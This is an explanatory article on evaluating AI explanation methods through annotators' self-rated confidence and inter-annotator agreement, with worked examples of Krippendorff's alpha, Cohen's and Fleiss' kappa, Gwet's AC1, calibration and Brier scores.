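# Annotator confidence and agreement as a test of whether explanations are useful

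## What the test is and what it is meant to show

An explanation method produces reasons for the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It may highlight the words that most influenced the model's classification of a film review as positive, or generate a sentence supporting that classification. Researchers often test whether such a method is useful by having people label a set of items with and without the explanations. These annotators may be crowdworkers, volunteers or experts. They report how sure they are of their labels (self-rated confidence), and the researcher calculates how closely their labels match (inter-annotator agreement). If both measures are higher with the explanations, the researcher concludes that the explanations were useful.

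*Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing* (Schuff, 2024) describes a few common forms of explanation for models that process language. A saliency explanation shades each word of the input according to its influence on the output, while a rationale marks words as relevant or irrelevant. Supporting facts are sentences picked from a source text. For a question about the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi, they might be one sentence that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari and another that gives the Kalahari's size. Free-text explanations are new sentences that the system generates. Schuff concedes that many of these are really justifications, which offer evidence that an output is correct but do not necessarily show how the model arrived at it.

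### Moderators with and without explanations

For example, moderators might be asked to decide whether posts on a social network are hidden advertisements, after a model has already produced a verdict on each post. In the first round the moderators see only the posts, and in the second they also see an explanation of the model's verdict, such as a note that the post contains a discount code and a link to a platform for paid partnerships. The researcher then compares the moderators' confidence and agreement between the two rounds.

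Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Loop*, ran a study much like this one. Eleven volunteers, four of them legal experts, labelled 200 Instagram posts as sponsored or not. Some saw only the captions, some also saw explanations from the language model GPT-3.5, and four worked in both set-ups. The team compared how much the volunteers agreed with each other in each set-up, and afterwards asked them a yes-or-no question about whether the explanations had helped them feel more confident.

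The reasoning behind the test is plausible. Moderators hesitate and disagree partly because evidence is easy to miss. One may notice a discount code that another scrolls past. An explanation that points to the code shows everyone the same evidence. If it makes that evidence clear, the moderators should become more confident and agree more.

However, anyone who infers from higher confidence and agreement that an explanation is helpful must also assume that the annotators converged on the right answer, and for the right reason. This assumption is easy to leave unstated.

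An invented example shows why the first half of that premise matters. Suppose each moderator, working alone, labels 80% of posts correctly, and their mistakes are independent. With two possible labels, a pair of moderators agrees when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so they agree on 68% of posts. If good explanations raise each moderator's accuracy to 95%, and the remaining mistakes are still independent, agreement rises to about 90%. But suppose instead that the explanations are merely persuasive, so that every moderator always adopts the model's verdict, and the model is right on only 70% of posts. Agreement is then 100%, higher than with the helpful explanations, even though accuracy has fallen from 80% to 70%. These harmful explanations might well produce more confidence too, since each moderator now has a ready-made argument for every label.

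This failure, in which people follow a model's advice when it is wrong, is usually called overreliance. The other half of the premise, that the reason is right, can fail even when the labels are correct. For example, a model may correctly label a post as an advertisement but cite the brand's name as the reason. A moderator who learns from that explanation will go on to flag posts by unpaid fans who mention the same brand.

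The comparison is also hard to interpret because an explanation usually reveals the model's prediction. The sample explanation that Bertaglia and colleagues print mentions a discount code "indicating a partnership", which makes it clear that the model favoured the "sponsored" label. Moderators might have converged just as much if they had seen only the word "sponsored". To separate the effect of the reason from the effect of the prediction, a researcher needs a prediction-only condition, in which a comparison group sees the model's prediction without an explanation. The comparison group in the Instagram study saw neither the prediction nor an explanation.

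### Three meanings of "useful"

People want explanations for various purposes. *Human-Centered Evaluation of Explanations* (Boyd-Graber, Carton and colleagues, 2022) mentions diagnosing a model's faults, improving decisions, adjusting trust and auditing for bias. It also distinguishes how people receive an explanation (whether they find it easy to follow, how much mental effort it takes) from whether it helps them reach their goal. To judge the moderators' test, we need to separate only three meanings of "useful".

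An explanation can help moderators label posts more accurately. Comparing their labels with correct ones tests this directly.

An explanation can also help people understand what the model does. A moderator who understands the model can predict which posts it will flag, including those it will flag wrongly. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) describe a task that measures this ability, now known as forward simulation. Participants receive an input and an explanation and have to say what the model's output was, whether or not it was correct. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) point out that guessing is easier when the model's outputs match what people already believe. If the model is accurate, participants can often guess its output by answering the question themselves, without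 understanding the model at all.

Finally, an explanation can improve the annotator's experience by reducing the effort the work takes or the doubt they feel about it. This is valuable in itself to someone with several hundred posts to annotate.

Self-rated confidence is direct evidence about the annotator's experience, because feeling sure is part of it. Whether confidence also tracks correct decisions is a separate empirical question that depends on calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches the share of decisions that are right.

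Agreement describes a group, not any one annotator. Strictly speaking, it measures none of the three, though it comes closest to measuring better decisions. If each post has one correct label, two moderators who disagree cannot both be right, so low agreement proves that somebody is making mistakes. High agreement does not prove that the labels are correct. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, compare annotators to witnesses of an event, two of whom may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

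Consistency has some value apart from correctness. A regulator wants its staff to treat like cases alike, and a developer wants training labels that do not depend on who supplied them. Bertaglia and colleagues had both uses in mind, since they wanted to improve data for machine learning and to simulate the work of an official who flags undisclosed advertising. But consistency is of little use to a regulator if its staff consistently fine the wrong people.

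Neither confidence nor agreement directly measures how well annotators understand the model, and both can fall when understanding improves. For example, an explanation might reveal that the model flags any post containing a heart symbol. Moderators who see it would understand the model far better than before. But they would also trust its verdicts less, feel less sure of their own earlier labels, and perhaps disagree about which verdicts to keep, so the explanation would fail a test based on confidence and agreement.

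### Convincing people and describing the model

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce convincing sentences, but nothing in that training ties them to what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. They write that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome of all in this case.

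A faithful explanation need not be a good argument. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adopts researcher Oana-Maria Camburu's definition, under which faithfulness concerns the model's own decision process, not whether the explanation gives a correct argument for the task. If the model flagged a post because of a heart symbol, the faithful explanation mentions the symbol, even if that reason looks foolish.

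Confidence and agreement measure plausibility, since both record how people responded to what they saw. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the accuracy of people's decisions is no better as a test of whether an explanation describes the model's reasoning. In their example, a system highlights words in a text and claims that they drove the model's decision. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they accept the model's output when the highlighting looks sensible, reject it when it looks odd, and make better decisions as a result. The explanations help with the task even though their claims about the model's reasoning are false by design.

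The two authors conclude from this that human judgement of explanations should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue. That seems too strong for a tool whose only purpose is to help moderators notice discount codes, since a convincing and correct pointer is useful to them whatever the model computed. The warning is fair when the user, like the judge, relies on the explanation as a true report of the model's reasoning.

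*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this distinction and adds a requirement of independence, meaning that any check on an explanation must be able to refute it. The paper describes earlier work on explanation methods whose output stays the same after researchers randomise the model's weights, so the output cannot depend on anything the model has learned. A test of confidence and agreement would not expose such a method, because annotators who saw the same highlights beside the same verdict would have no reason to respond differently.

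### From reliability check to measure of success

Agreement statistics began with a more modest purpose. Krippendorff's alpha comes from content analysis, where trained coders sort texts into categories. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) describes the question behind it as how far one can trust data to represent something worth analysing.

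Computational linguists took up the idea in the 1990s. Dialogue researchers had been supporting their analyses with a few examples and leaving readers to decide whether the interpretation was plausible. When they began to report agreement, each team calculated it differently. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, showed that four of these measures were not comparable and that none allowed for chance. She proposed that the field borrow kappa, a chance-corrected statistic closely related to alpha, from content analysis.

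Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, explains the reasoning behind this use. A team writes guidelines that are meant to define the correct label for every item. No answer key exists, because the annotators are there to create one, so the team checks whether different people who apply the guidelines get the same result. If they do not, the team revises the guidelines and tries again before starting full-scale annotation. Agreement shows that the process is reliable, which is necessary but not sufficient for correct labels. Craggs and McGee Wood (2005), in *Evaluating Discourse and Dialogue Coding Schemes*, likewise observed that no statistical test can determine whether an annotation is worthwhile.

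Evaluation of explanations grew up separately. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in 2017 that it rested largely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and set out three levels at which researchers could do better:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users to real work. Doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, for instance, and the researcher looks at whether they catch more errors. An important baseline is how much explanations written by people would have helped.
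- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task, so that laypeople can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, attempt forward simulation, or say what would have to change in an input for the model's output to change.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher scores a formal property such as sparsity (roughly, how few features a model uses), which makes sense once human studies have shown that the property helps.

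A test on a company's own moderators doing their daily work would be application-grounded, and the same test on volunteers would be human-grounded. These levels specify who does which task, but not what the researcher should count as success. None of the example experiments that Doshi-Velez and Kim list uses participants' confidence or agreement as its outcome.

Explanation research at first often used agreement statistics for their original purpose, which was to check whether annotations were reliable. *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (2020) had annotators rank explanations of fact-checking verdicts and used alpha to check how reliable the rankings were. For one criterion, they were not reliable at all. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) had raters score explanations of bird classifications and likewise treated their agreement as a precondition for interpreting the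 scores.

The Instagram study uses alpha both to measure the reliability of labels and to evaluate explanations. Before the main experiment, four annotators labelled 1,283 posts so that the team could compare several models. All four labelled a shared sample of 50, and the team used the alpha on that sample, about 0.53, to judge how reliable the test labels were. In the main experiment, the team treated a higher alpha with explanations as evidence in favour of the explanations.

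Alpha is calculated the same way whether or not annotators see explanations, but it is harder to interpret when they do. Artstein requires annotators to work independently, so that their agreement comes from a shared understanding of the guidelines and not from discussion of particular cases. When every annotator in a group reads the same explanation of a case, some of their agreement may be agreement with the model. Alpha cannot separate this from agreement that arises because each annotator has seen the evidence more clearly. Researchers usually measure agreement instead of accuracy because the correct answers are unknown, but sometimes they know some of them. Bertaglia and colleagues had a known answer for the 15% of posts that carried a plain disclosure such as "#ad", and used those posts as an attention check.

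## How agreement between annotators is calculated

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. If two moderators give the same label to nine out of ten posts, their agreement is 90%. Many annotation projects report only this figure, as Artstein and Poesio observed in their survey, but it is hard to compare across studies.

The main problem with observed agreement is that chance inflates it. Two moderators who toss a coin for every post will agree on about half of them. If they choose at random among three options, such as by adding "unsure", they will agree on about a third. Chance agreement also depends on how common each label is. Artstein and Poesio repeat an example in which 95% of the utterances in some dialogues are statements and 5% are requests for information. Annotators who assign the two labels at random in those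 proportions will both choose "statement" for 90.25% of utterances and both choose "request" for 0.25%. They will therefore agree on 90.5% without reading any of the utterances, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

The bottom of the scale has no clear meaning either. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) points out that two annotators reach 0% only by disagreeing on every item, which is unlikely unless they have worked together.

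With more than two annotators, a researcher might count an item as agreed only when everybody gives it the same label. Unanimity becomes less likely as annotators are added, even if their accuracy stays the same. The moderators in the earlier invented example each label 80% of posts correctly and make independent mistakes. Two of them agree on 68% of posts, three agree unanimously on 52%, and five on only 33%. In 1971, the statistician Joseph Fleiss addressed this problem by measuring the share of pairs that agree. If two of three moderators say yes to a post, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the post scores one third. The average over all pairs stays at 68% however many moderators take part.

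### Alpha, step by step

Krippendorff's alpha also compares labels in pairs, but it starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how often two labels given to the same item differ. Expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from the pool of all labels, regardless of item, would differ. Alpha is 1 when annotators never disagree about an item, and 0 when the labels have nothing to do with the items, since observed and expected disagreement are then equal. A value of 0.6 means that annotators disagree 40% as often as expected by chance. Alpha can fall below 0 through sampling error or because annotators disagree systematically.

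Suppose two moderators decide whether each of ten posts is an advertisement. Without explanations, they both say yes to four posts, both say no to two, and disagree on the other four. Krippendorff arranges such data in a coincidence matrix, which counts pairs of labels. The matrix counts each post twice, once with the first moderator's label first and once with the second's first, because it should not matter which moderator gave which label. A post with two yeses adds 2 to the yes–yes cell, and a post they disagree on adds 1 each to the yes–no and no–yes cells.

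| | Yes | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes** | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| **No** | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| **Total** | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The moderators gave 20 labels in total, 12 yeses and 8 noes. The two mixed cells hold 8 of the 20 entries, so observed disagreement is 8/20 = 0.40. Expected disagreement is the chance of getting one yes and one no, in either order, when two of the 20 labels are drawn at random without replacement. That chance is (12 × 8 + 8 × 12) / (20 × 19) = 192/380, or about 0.505. Alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.505 = 0.21.

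When the moderators see explanations, they both say yes to five posts, both say no to four, and split on one, which gives 11 yeses and 9 noes. Observed disagreement is 2/20 = 0.10, expected disagreement is (2 × 11 × 9)/380 = 0.521, and alpha is 0.81.

Finally, suppose the explanations only argue that a post is an advertisement. The moderators both say yes to nine posts and split on the tenth. They agree on 90% of posts, as they did with the balanced explanations. But the pool now holds 19 yeses and one no, so expected disagreement is (2 × 19 × 1)/380 = 0.10. That equals the observed disagreement, so alpha is 0.

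Expected disagreement differs in all three conditions because the researcher recalculates it from the labels that the moderators gave in each one. An explanation can change alpha by making moderators disagree less about individual posts. It can also change alpha by changing how often they use each label, even if they disagree as often as before.

### Missing labels and graded ratings

Crowdworkers seldom label every item, but alpha can still be calculated when labels are missing. For each item, the researcher counts every ordered pair of labels and divides the count by one less than the number of labels the item received. An item with three matching labels has six ordered pairs, so it adds 6/2 = 3 to the matrix, one for each label. An item with a single label has no pairs and is left out. Krippendorff gives an example in which four observers sort twelve items into five categories. Seven of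 the 48 possible labels are missing, and one item has only one label, which leaves 40 labels to pair. Alpha for these data is 0.743.

That calculation treats the five categories as nominal, meaning that they are mere names and any two different labels are equally far apart. Often they are not. If moderators rate how likely a post is to be an advertisement on a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 and a 5 are nearly in agreement. Alpha accommodates this through a distance function, which sets how much each kind of disagreement counts towards both the observed and the expected total:

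- For nominal labels, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they do not.
- For interval ratings, where the steps on the scale are equal, it is the square of the difference. A 1 and a 4 are nine times as far apart as a 1 and a 2.
- For ordinal ratings, where only the order means anything, it depends on how many of the labels in the data lie between the two ranks, counting half of those at each end. The distance is the square of that number.

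Krippendorff's data contain nine 1s, thirteen 2s and ten 3s, so the ordinal distance between 1 and 2 is (4.5 + 6.5)² = 11², and the distance between 1 and 3 is (4.5 + 13 + 5)² = 22.5². Alpha rises from 0.743 to 0.815 if the five categories are treated as ranks, and to 0.849 if they are treated as equally spaced numbers.

The choice of distance between ratings can change alpha considerably. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers judge how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, from sure loser (0) to likely winner (3). Most of their disagreements were one step apart. For the same ratings, alpha is 0.76 if they are treated as ordinal and 0.48 if they are treated as nominal. Artstein and Poesio praise the freedom to choose a distance but warn that it makes alpha hard to interpret when there is no natural choice.

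Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, objects in particular to the ordinal distances, which have no straightforward meaning outside the sample because they depend on how often annotators used each rank. He proposes simpler fixed weights. His objection has some merit in a test of explanations, because if the explanations lead people to use the middle of the scale less, a disagreement between a 3 and a 4 will count differently in the two conditions.

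### When nearly all labels are the same

The one-sided explanation produced 90% agreement but an alpha of 0. This pattern is usually called the prevalence effect. Feinstein and Cicchetti described it in 1990 as a paradox of Cohen's kappa, and Gwet notes that it applies equally to alpha and other statistics that compute chance agreement in a similar way. When one label is very common, the agreement expected by chance is already high, so a few disagreements can bring observed agreement down to that level.

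Artstein and Poesio show algebraically that kappa is close to a simple proportion when two annotators use a rare label equally often and both the rare label and the disagreements make up a small part of the data. This is the proportion of items given the rare label by one annotator that also get it from the other. With the one-sided explanation, one moderator said no once and the other did not say no to the same item, so the proportion is 0 out of 1.

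If both moderators had said no to the tenth post, alpha would have been 1. If both had said yes, every label would have been the same and alpha would have been undefined, because the formula divides by expected disagreement, which would have been 0.

Statisticians disagree about whether this behaviour is a defect. Gwet, in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, lists it among kappa's "many well-documented deficiencies" and considers the values unduly low when annotators agree almost perfectly. He argues that kappa and alpha estimate chance agreement as though annotators had produced every label by chance, when they actually guess on a small part of the items at most. People who guess should spread their labels roughly evenly, so a heavily skewed set of labels is a sign of little guessing.

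He therefore designed a statistic called AC1, in which chance agreement is highest when all labels are equally common and falls as one label becomes more common than the rest. With two labels, chance agreement is 2 × (share of yes) × (share of no). For the one-sided explanation, that is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095) = 0.89.

| Condition | Percentage agreement | Alpha | AC1 |
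|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 60% | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Balanced explanations | 90% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| One-sided explanations | 90% | 0.00 | 0.89 |

Quarfoot and Levine (2016), in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, recommend a weighted version of Gwet's AC1 for unevenly distributed labels, along with the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, which assumes that chance makes every label equally likely. This assumption has a known weakness: a researcher can raise the score by adding options nobody uses. An unused "unsure" button would raise the Brennan–Prediger value for the one-sided explanation from 0.80 to 0.85, but would raise AC1 only from 0.889 to 0.895.

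Krippendorff takes the opposite view in *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding*, arguing that when labels hardly vary, the data contain little information about whether the annotators are reliable, and a low coefficient reflects this. He proposes reporting the amount of information alongside alpha, as one reports the power of a statistical test. Artstein and Poesio agree that a low value is justified. They take reliability to imply an ability to tell categories apart. If most answers are yes, an annotator who says yes to everything without looking will usually agree with others and be right, without showing that ability.

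The dispute is partly over the meaning of "reliability". *Do Not Force Agreement* (2016), a reply to Krippendorff by his critics, defends the common view that a reliability coefficient indicates how far coders agree, and argues that Krippendorff himself once treated "reliability" and "agreement" as synonyms. A value of 0 alongside 90% agreement looks absurd if the coefficient is meant to indicate agreement, but it is reasonable if the coefficient is meant to establish whether the labels reflect real differences among the posts, since these labels record almost none. According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), complaints about the paradoxes of alpha and kappa have been growing since 2013, yet the two remain dominant.

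Either statistic can mislead when used to test explanations, as the table shows. Suppose six of the ten posts are advertisements, and without explanations the moderators were right about every post on which they agreed. Then 16 of their 20 labels were correct. With the one-sided explanations, both said yes to all six advertisements and to three ordinary posts, and they split on the last one, so only 13 labels were correct. AC1 rose from 0.23 to 0.89 while accuracy fell from 80% to 65%. AC1 is also higher for the one-sided explanations than for the balanced ones.

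But suppose instead that all ten posts are advertisements. The labels in the table stay the same, but now 12 of 20 are correct without explanations and 19 of 20 are correct with the one-sided ones. Accuracy rises from 60% to 95% while alpha falls from 0.21 to 0. If researchers report how often annotators used each label alongside whichever coefficient they choose, readers can see that one of these cases may have occurred, but they need the correct answers to tell which.

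### Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa

Both kappas share one formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa (1960) uses how often each annotator gives each label. If one moderator says yes to 80% of posts and another to 40%, they will both say yes by chance to 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of posts. Fleiss' kappa pools everyone's labels and assumes that each annotator says yes at the pooled rate. This makes it closer to Scott's pi, an older statistic, than to Cohen's kappa. The name has caused confusion, and Artstein and Poesio found that studies claiming to extend Cohen's kappa to several annotators often report Fleiss' kappa.

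Whether Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa differ depends on how the moderators voted on the four posts where they disagreed without explanations. If each moderator said yes to two of the four, then each said yes to six posts overall. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and both kappas equal (0.60 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.17. But if one moderator said yes to all four, that moderator said yes to eight posts overall and the other to four. Chance agreement under Cohen's method drops to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, and Cohen's kappa rises to 0.29. Fleiss' kappa stays at 0.17 and alpha at 0.21.

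Hayes and Krippendorff regard this as a serious flaw, because a consistent difference in how willing two moderators are to say yes is evidence of unreliability, yet it raises Cohen's kappa. They conclude that the statistic should not be used to assess the reliability of data. Artstein and Poesio are more lenient. They ask the reader to imagine two stock analysts, an optimist who tends to recommend buying and a pessimist who tends to recommend selling. These two will agree less often than like-minded analysts would, but when they do agree, their advice deserves more trust, and Cohen's kappa accounts for this.

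The choice between the two methods rarely matters much in practice. Artstein and Poesio write that they needed a lot of experimentation to invent an example in which the methods fell on opposite sides of 0.80, and the values were still only 0.7995 and 0.8013. The gap also shrinks with more annotators. In one of their studies, which had 18 annotators, alpha and a variant based on individual habits never differed beyond the third decimal place.

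The choice of coefficient could matter when a test of explanations has only two or three annotators. One moderator may start to follow the model's reasoning while another keeps ignoring it, so that they say yes at increasingly different rates. For a regulator who wants any moderator to give the same post the same verdict, this divergence is added disagreement. Alpha and Fleiss' kappa count it in full, whereas Cohen's kappa discounts some of it.

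For nominal labels with none missing, alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a correction for small samples. Alpha is higher by (1 − kappa) divided by the total number of labels. With 20 labels, a kappa of 0.17 corresponds to an alpha of 0.21, but with several hundred labels the difference is too small to show after rounding.

### What counts as high agreement

One of the two widely used sets of conventions for interpreting agreement scores comes from content analysis. In a 1980 textbook, Krippendorff suggested relying on data with an alpha above 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.8. Carletta introduced these thresholds to computational linguists in 1996, and they have aimed for 0.8, or failing that 0.67 (often written as 0.667), ever since. Artstein and Poesio note that Krippendorff had proposed the lower bound very cautiously. By 2004 he considered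 0.8 the minimum for any serious purpose, and even that "a pretty low standard".

The second set comes from medical research, where Landis and Koch proposed verbal labels for kappa in 1977. They called agreement slight up to 0.2, fair up to 0.4, moderate up to 0.6, substantial up to 0.8 and almost perfect above that. The alpha of 0.53 from the preliminary round of the Instagram study is moderate by this standard but too low for even a tentative conclusion by Krippendorff's.

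Neither set of cut-offs follows from the mathematics, and how much agreement is enough depends on what the labels are for. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) questioned the 0.8 cut-off because content analysts in the 1970s used their data to look for a correlation between two variables, whereas computational linguists mostly use theirs to train models. Their simulations showed that a model can learn well from labels with low agreement if the mistakes are random. It may learn badly from labels with high agreement if the few disagreements follow a pattern, because the model learns that pattern too.

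The conventions are even less useful for judging a rise in agreement. They were designed for deciding whether one set of labels is reliable enough to use, whereas a test of explanations compares two sets. A rise from 0.79 to 0.81 crosses the threshold and one from 0.30 to 0.65 does not, but that does not make the smaller rise more important.

A cut-off also hides how uncertain the values are. In the ten-post example, alpha rose from 0.21 to 0.81 with the balanced explanations, passing the 0.8 cut-off. If the moderators had disagreed on one more post, it would have been about 0.6, below both of Krippendorff's cut-offs. Even with 40 articles and five observers, Hayes and Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The researcher needs a confidence interval for the difference between the two alphas. Showing that alpha is significantly above 0 does not help,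 since trained annotators nearly always agree more often than chance would predict.

Even a large and well-established rise in agreement may be worth little. Its value depends on how many more posts the moderators now treat consistently, how serious an inconsistent decision is, and whether the decisions are right.

### Reliability and validity

No agreement statistic can show whether the labels are correct, because the calculation doesn't use the correct answers. Suppose 19 of the 20 labels on the ten posts with balanced explanations are correct. If every yes became a no and every no became a yes, only one label would be correct. But the moderators would still agree on the same nine posts, and the yes and no rows and columns of the coincidence matrix would only swap places, so alpha would still be 0.81.

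Alpha therefore measures reliability (whether other annotators following the same instructions would produce much the same labels), not validity (whether the labels are true). It also does not show why annotators agree, and it can rise simply because they have all read the same explanation.

In *Intercoder Agreement with ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff separates replicability, which agreement between coders can establish, from accuracy, which is how well the labels match a trusted standard. He ranks accuracy as the stronger evidence but recommends replicability, because a trusted standard is rarely available, and where one exists there is little reason to have people label the data again. That argument suits a team producing labels, but a researcher testing an explanation method does not need the labels themselves and can choose posts whose correct answers are already known.

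## What self-rated confidence measures

Measuring agreement requires at least two annotators, but a researcher can ask a single annotator how confident they are. The wording of the question matters because several questions that seem to be about confidence measure different things.

### Ways of asking

One way to measure confidence is to ask people to rate it after every decision. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated AI system. For each puzzle, participants chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 ("not at all confident") to 4 ("totally confident"). Then they saw the advice and could change both the answer and the rating. Since each rating belongs to a particular decision, a researcher can compare ratings before and after the advice, and ratings of right answers with ratings of wrong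 ones. But a 3 on this scale does not correspond to any particular chance of being right, so the researcher cannot say whether people who choose it are too confident.

Asking for a probability solves that problem. If a moderator gives 80% confidence to each of 50 post labels, about 40 should be correct. With two possible labels, the scale usually runs from 50% (a guess) to 100%, because anyone who thought a label less than 50% likely would choose the other one.

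A single rating at the end of the session takes less time but doesn't show which decisions the annotator doubted. If annotators estimate how many posts they labelled correctly, the researcher can compare the estimate with the true number. But that estimate may differ from the average of separate ratings. Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, notes that people tend to be overconfident when they rate each answer, but not when they estimate how many answers in a series were right, a number they sometimes underestimate.

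An "unsure" box gives a rough measure of doubt, since each annotator decides how much doubt is enough to tick it. If the tick replaces the label, the researcher never learns whether the annotator would have been right. This can make comparisons between conditions misleading. If explanations halve the number of ticks, for example, accuracy on the labelled posts may fall simply because annotators are labelling hard posts they would otherwise have skipped. Asking for a best guess along with the tick avoids this problem.

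Finally, a researcher can ask annotators whether the explanations made them feel more confident, as Bertaglia and colleagues did in the Instagram study. This measures their opinion of the explanations, not a change in confidence, because they usually can't know how confident they would have been about the same posts without explanations. They may say yes because the explanations seemed intelligent, or because they think the researcher wants them to. To show a change, the researcher needs confidence ratings made with and without explanations.

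People's ratings of how useful advice was can also be a poor guide to how much it helped them. Fregosi and colleagues' system labelled each piece of advice with high, medium or low confidence, and participants rated the advice's usefulness on a four-point scale. When high-confidence advice was right and low-confidence advice was wrong, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. When the labels were misleading, it rose by only 2. Yet the average usefulness ratings were nearly the same, at 2.21 with accurate labels and 2.09 with misleading ones. The ratings depended much more on the label itself, averaging 2.48 for high-confidence advice and 1.87 for low-confidence advice. A confidently worded explanation could well have a similar effect, although these labels were not explanations.

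### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers who have a probability for each decision and know the correct answers can check an annotator's calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. They can also check discrimination, which Koriat calls resolution. This is how well confidence separates the annotator's right decisions from the wrong ones.

People's confidence ratings can be well calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers, or the reverse. A moderator who is right about 70% of posts and says "70%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but no one can use those ratings to tell which labels are wrong. A moderator who says "100%" for every right label and "90%" for every wrong one discriminates perfectly, but is far too confident about the mistakes.

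The simplest measure of calibration is the gap between average confidence and accuracy:

gap = mean confidence − share of decisions that are right

A positive gap means overconfidence. The Brier score is stricter, because it compares confidence with the outcome of each decision:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who says "50%" every time scores 0.25. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

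To measure discrimination alone, researchers often use the area under a curve. They use each confidence level as a cut-off and plot the share of right decisions rated at or above it against the share of wrong ones. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect discrimination, and 0.5 means none. Only the order of the ratings matters, so this measure also works with a four-point scale.

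Suppose moderators make 100 decisions without explanations and 100 with them, and get 70 right in each set. For simplicity, they rate their confidence as either 50%, when they are guessing, or 100%, when they are certain. Without explanations, they are certain about 35 of their 70 right decisions and 5 of their 30 wrong ones. With explanations, they are certain about 46 of the right decisions and 18 of the wrong ones.

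| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions that are right | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mean confidence | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Mean confidence when right | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Gap | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Area under the curve | 0.67 | 0.53 |

With explanations, the moderators' mean confidence has risen but their accuracy has not changed, so they are now overconfident by 12 percentage points. A researcher who looked only at mean confidence would report this as an improvement. Their Brier score is worse than if they had said "50%" for every post, and their confidence now barely distinguishes correct decisions from errors. Without explanations, 35 of the 40 decisions they were certain about were right (88%). With explanations, 46 of 64 were right (72%), which is barely better than their overall accuracy.

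The gap of zero without explanations makes the moderators look slightly better calibrated than they were. They were correct on 58% of the posts where they said they were guessing, so they were underconfident there. They were overconfident where they felt certain, and the two errors cancelled out. A researcher can see this by checking accuracy at each level of confidence.

The area under the curve tends to be higher when the task is easier, so if explanations improve accuracy, the area may rise for that reason alone. Psychologists therefore also use meta-d′, which estimates how well someone who used all their information would have to tell the two kinds of post apart to produce the confidence ratings the annotator gave. Comparing meta-d′ with d′, which measures how well the annotator actually tells the posts apart, shows how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong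 ones, given their level of skill.

### Why confidence and agreement rise together

Koriat's self-consistency model suggests that confidence and agreement partly measure the same thing. In the model, someone answering a two-choice question calls to mind a small sample of considerations, perhaps seven. They may be facts, associations or hunches, and each favours one answer. The person chooses the answer that most of the considerations favour, and feels more confident the more one-sided the sample is. People with similar experience sample from much the same pool of considerations, so most of them choose the answer that the pool favours.

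If 70% of the considerations in the pool favour one answer, a person who samples seven will choose that answer 87% of the time. At least six of the seven will favour it in about 33% of samples, but at least six will favour the other answer in only 0.4%. People who give the minority answer have therefore nearly always drawn a mixed sample, so the model predicts that they will be less confident than people who give the majority answer, whether or not the majority is right.

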